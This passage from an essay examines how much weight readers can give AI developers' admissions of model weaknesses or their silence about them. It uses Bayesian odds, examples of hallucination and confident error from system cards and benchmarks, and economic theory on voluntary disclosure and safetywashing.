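The odds before the report are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is 0.60/0.05, or 12. Multiplying them gives odds of 5.14 to 1, which is again a probability of about 84%.

If developers include the warning as boilerplate for half of all models without the weakness, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, and the warning raises the probability of the weakness only from 30% to 34%. The table also includes a secretive developer, who rarely reports anything.

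| Type of reporting | Reported if present | Reported if absent | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly candid | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |
| Boilerplate | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| Secretive | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |

An admission from the secretive developer is almost as convincing as one from the candid developer, because neither often reports a weakness that isn't there. But silence from the candid developer halves the probability that the weakness exists, while silence from the secretive one barely changes it.

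The real rates are unknown. To estimate them, researchers would have to test many models for the same weakness and compare the results with what each developer had reported. They would also need to define the weakness precisely. Every language model sometimes states something false, so a warning that a model "may hallucinate" is almost certainly true and gives the reader almost no new information. A warning that a model makes more factual errors than its predecessor is more useful because it could easily have been false.

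### From one model to models in general

Even a completely reliable admission may concern only one version of one model. A broader claim needs more evidence at each step:

1. **This model has the weakness.** The statement should give the version, the date and the conditions of the test. An independent replication makes it much stronger.
2. **This developer's models have it.** The weakness should recur in newer models, including those that the developer tried to fix.
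3. **Models from several developers have it.** Someone should test them on the same questions under the same conditions.
4. **Models that developers train or test in a certain way tend to have it.** There should be a shared mechanism, preferably with an experiment in which changing the suspected cause changes the weakness.

Confidence should fall with each step from a narrower claim to a broader one. Suppose a reader is 84% sure of the first claim and, at each of three later steps, 84% sure that the broader claim holds if the narrower one does. The reader should then be only about 50% sure of the last claim (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.498).

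Independent replication is often missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences may come from different settings, but this is hard to check because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Developers' own reports lacked such details most often.

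### Confident error as a test case

OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, is a good example of a dated, specific admission. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released an update meant to make replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in a system card addendum published the same day that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures. The new version still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

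This admission has a high likelihood ratio because OpenAI named both versions and had no obvious reason to invent bad news about a product it was releasing. If the two versions were equally accurate and the six measures were independent, the older version would do better on all six by chance only once in 64 times. The measures probably overlap, so the result is less decisive than that. Other scores fell too, including the score on the hardest version of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, which dropped from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

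The admission is less precise than it could be, because OpenAI charted the factual error rates without giving the figures in the text. It also doesn't quite establish confident error, because a rise in factual errors doesn't show whether the model expressed any doubt. An outside test of both versions could fill these gaps, but OpenAI has replaced the earlier version in ChatGPT, so outsiders may no longer be able to run it.

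The second step is easier because the problem has clearly recurred at OpenAI. The company warned in 2023 that GPT-4 could be confidently wrong, and three years later GPT-5.5 still usually guessed on AA-Omniscience when it lacked the right answer. However, the comparison between Luna and the August model suggests that the problem can shrink from one generation to the next.

AA-Omniscience is also the best evidence for the third step, because an outside company asks models from many developers the same questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually guessed too, so confident error isn't limited to OpenAI's models. But not every leading model has this weakness, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon seldom guessed.

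Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) draws a gloomier conclusion from the same test. It takes Carbon's leading net score of only 54, on a scale from −100 to +100, as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. But Carbon lost most of its points by declining to answer or answering only partially, so the score reflects large gaps in its knowledge and relatively few confident errors.

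A plausible mechanism for the fourth step is that developers share training and grading methods that reward guessing, which would explain why the weakness recurs. Google's results show that this mechanism doesn't make confident error unavoidable. They may support the explanation if Google got them by penalising wrong answers in training. Google may instead have tuned its models for this kind of test, in which case the models might still guess when a question assumes something false.

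The evidence therefore supports the claim that models tend to make confident errors when training and tests reward guessing, unless the developer counteracts this. OpenAI's admission about Luna in the addendum adds little to the evidence for this claim. Most of the support comes from tests across developers and from experiments on the mechanism.

### How the inference goes wrong

An admission can go out of date quickly. The two versions of Luna were only 22 days apart, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models within ten days that month. An old statement can also make a company's models sound safer than the company now believes. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low",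 citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Readers can also stretch a statement beyond its scope. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Experts had used the model on difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and found that it tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic was describing a fault in scientific judgement, which is not evidence that the model's stated probabilities are generally wrong.

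Test scores have the same problem. For example, Reuel and colleagues traced the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to MATH-500, one benchmark within the MATH family. Their system attaches the full path to each score so that readers can see which part of a benchmark it covers.

Several reports may depend on one source. Tom's Hardware and Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, both wrote about Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience, so the two articles provide evidence from only one test. In the invented example with a likelihood ratio of 12, two independent reports would raise the probability of a weakness from 30% to about 98%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 84%, the level reached after the first report.

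Voss also turns a test result into a claim about everyday use. Voss writes that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but Artificial Analysis gave Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%. The lower number may be the share of all the test's questions that Carbon got wrong, or it may belong to Argon, which had a rate of 4%. Either way, the figure comes from deliberately difficult questions that the model had to answer without search, so it doesn't measure how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

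A missing warning can make a model seem safe. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, but that doesn't suggest the models are well calibrated. When a weakness has a known common cause, even a candid developer's silence may not be very reassuring. If the cause makes the weakness 80% likely before anyone reads the card, silence lowers the probability only to 63% at the candid developer's reporting rates.

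### When silence is bad news

Some economists would go further and treat silence as evidence of a problem. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed versions of this argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. In theory, this assumption pushes nearly every seller to disclose.

Suppose five developers know their models' failure rates: 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If all of them keep quiet, customers assume the average, 6%. The developers at 2% and 4% do better by publishing. The average among the remaining three is now 8%, so the developer at 6% publishes too. That leaves an average of 9%, so the developer at 8% also publishes. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its model has the highest failure rate. Economists call this process unraveling.

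Silence lowered the probability of a weakness from 30% to 15% in the earlier calculation because developers there published bad news. In unraveling, they publish good news, so silence raises the probability. Suppose 70% of developers whose models lack the weakness publish a clean test result, while only 5% of those whose models have it can do so. If a developer publishes no result, the probability of the weakness rises from 30% to 58%. Readers should therefore ask whether a developer would have been proud of the missing number. If competitors all advertise their low hallucination rates and one company doesn't mention its own, that is weak evidence that its rate is high.

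The argument for unraveling assumes that every seller knows the quality of its product. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites work by Dye from 1985 showing that if some sellers don't know, those with poor products can hide among them. If the example also included five developers who never tested their models and whose failure rates average 6%, the developers at 2%, 4% and 6% would still publish. The five untested models and the two at 8% and 10% would then have an average failure rate of about 6.9%. The developers at 8% and 10% would stay silent because being judged by that average makes their models look better than they are. The same incentive could discourage testing, because a developer who never runs a test has no bad result to conceal.

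Customers also have to be suspicious enough about what they aren't told. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to reveal information to others. They revealed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, and the recipients weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they had repeated feedback. A chatbot user seldom gets such feedback, since a convincing false answer gives no sign that anything is wrong.

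A company may also stay silent about a good product. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that saying nothing can be the safest choice when the speaker doesn't know what the audience wants. A developer whose model declines many questions faces this problem, because a hospital may welcome the caution and a student may find it useless. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while somewhat lower-rated restaurants displayed theirs to stand out from those rated below them.

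Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review evidence from health care, education and finance, and conclude that unraveling, where sellers disclose their quality because buyers would take silence as a bad sign, often doesn't happen. They see this as a reason for third parties to measure and publish quality. They count a seller's own claims as disclosure only if outsiders can verify them, and many results in system cards would fail that test. Silence is probably a poor guide to quality in AI too, because readers can't tell a developer who withheld a result from one who never measured it.

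Silence may be unintentional. *Silent Revision* (2026), which studies unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks, points out that people who write change logs record the changes they know they intended and may miss the rest. Such inattention should affect every sort of change, so carelessness would be a less convincing explanation if the missing entries mostly concerned weakened commitments.

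### Warnings that protect the developer

Critics of self-reporting worry that a published limitation can benefit the company more than the public. Wan and colleagues note that companies have an incentive to publish test results as marketing, and that disclosing terms of use helps a company defend itself in court. OpenAI argued in response to the Raine family's lawsuit that their son had broken its terms. A general warning about unreliable answers could similarly let a company say that users knew the risk.

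The defensive motive weakens a warning as evidence, though the warning may still be true. A company that wants legal protection will warn about a problem whether or not its model has it, so a boilerplate warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This objection applies less to specific warnings. Lawyers might add "may contain errors" to any product, but they would have little reason to invent a finding that the latest update made the product worse.

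The wording of a limitations section can also help readers judge it. Smith and colleagues cite a description of three common styles in research papers. In a confessional, researchers beg reviewers to forgive the flaws. In a dismissal, they mention a limitation only to play it down. In a reflection, they explain how the uncertainty affects the results. Only a reflection shows readers which conclusions to trust less, though even a well-written one could omit the worst problem.

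Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe by disclosing information or meeting formal targets that do little to improve safety. They recommend audits by third parties and checks by the platforms that host models, and they argue that selective disclosure becomes harder when a model card has to agree with the developer's licence and usage policy. Comparing these documents would expose some contradictions, but not a weakness that is missing from all of them.

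### The price of candour

A developer who admits more weaknesses may look worse than one who hides them. Suppose there are ten possible weaknesses, and the models built by the candid and secretive developers from the earlier table each have a 30% chance of having each one. Both models then have three weaknesses on average. The candid developer reports about 2.2 weaknesses and the secretive one about 0.4, so someone who counts admissions will think the first model is nearly six times as bad.

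News coverage can have the same effect. Infobae could run its headline about Luna's errors only because OpenAI had compared the two versions and published the result. A company that skipped the comparison would have avoided the headline. In research, Smith and colleagues cite an observation from biomedicine that authors perceive a "transparency threshold", beyond which each further limitation they admit lowers their chance of publication, perhaps to zero.

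Admissions should still count as evidence, because a specific one makes it more likely that the model has the weakness. A fairer comparison would use an independent test of both models for the same weakness, or at least account for how much each developer normally reports. The rule on repairs in American law deals with a similar problem by excluding some relevant evidence so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. Texas allows a written notice of a defect as proof and so accepts a greater risk of discouraging improvements. Neither approach removes the conflict between encouraging candour and holding companies responsible for what they reveal.

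Outside evaluators face the same conflict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers what they should publish after working inside a company. If they publish nothing, developers may be more willing to let them in, but the public can't judge the findings and the company faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. Announcing only that a review took place has nearly the same drawback. Under one option in the paper, the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details, but the evaluators control the report. If the evaluators also say what they tested, readers could then treat the absence of a weakness from the report as stronger evidence that the evaluators didn't find it, because the company wouldn't have decided which findings to leave out.
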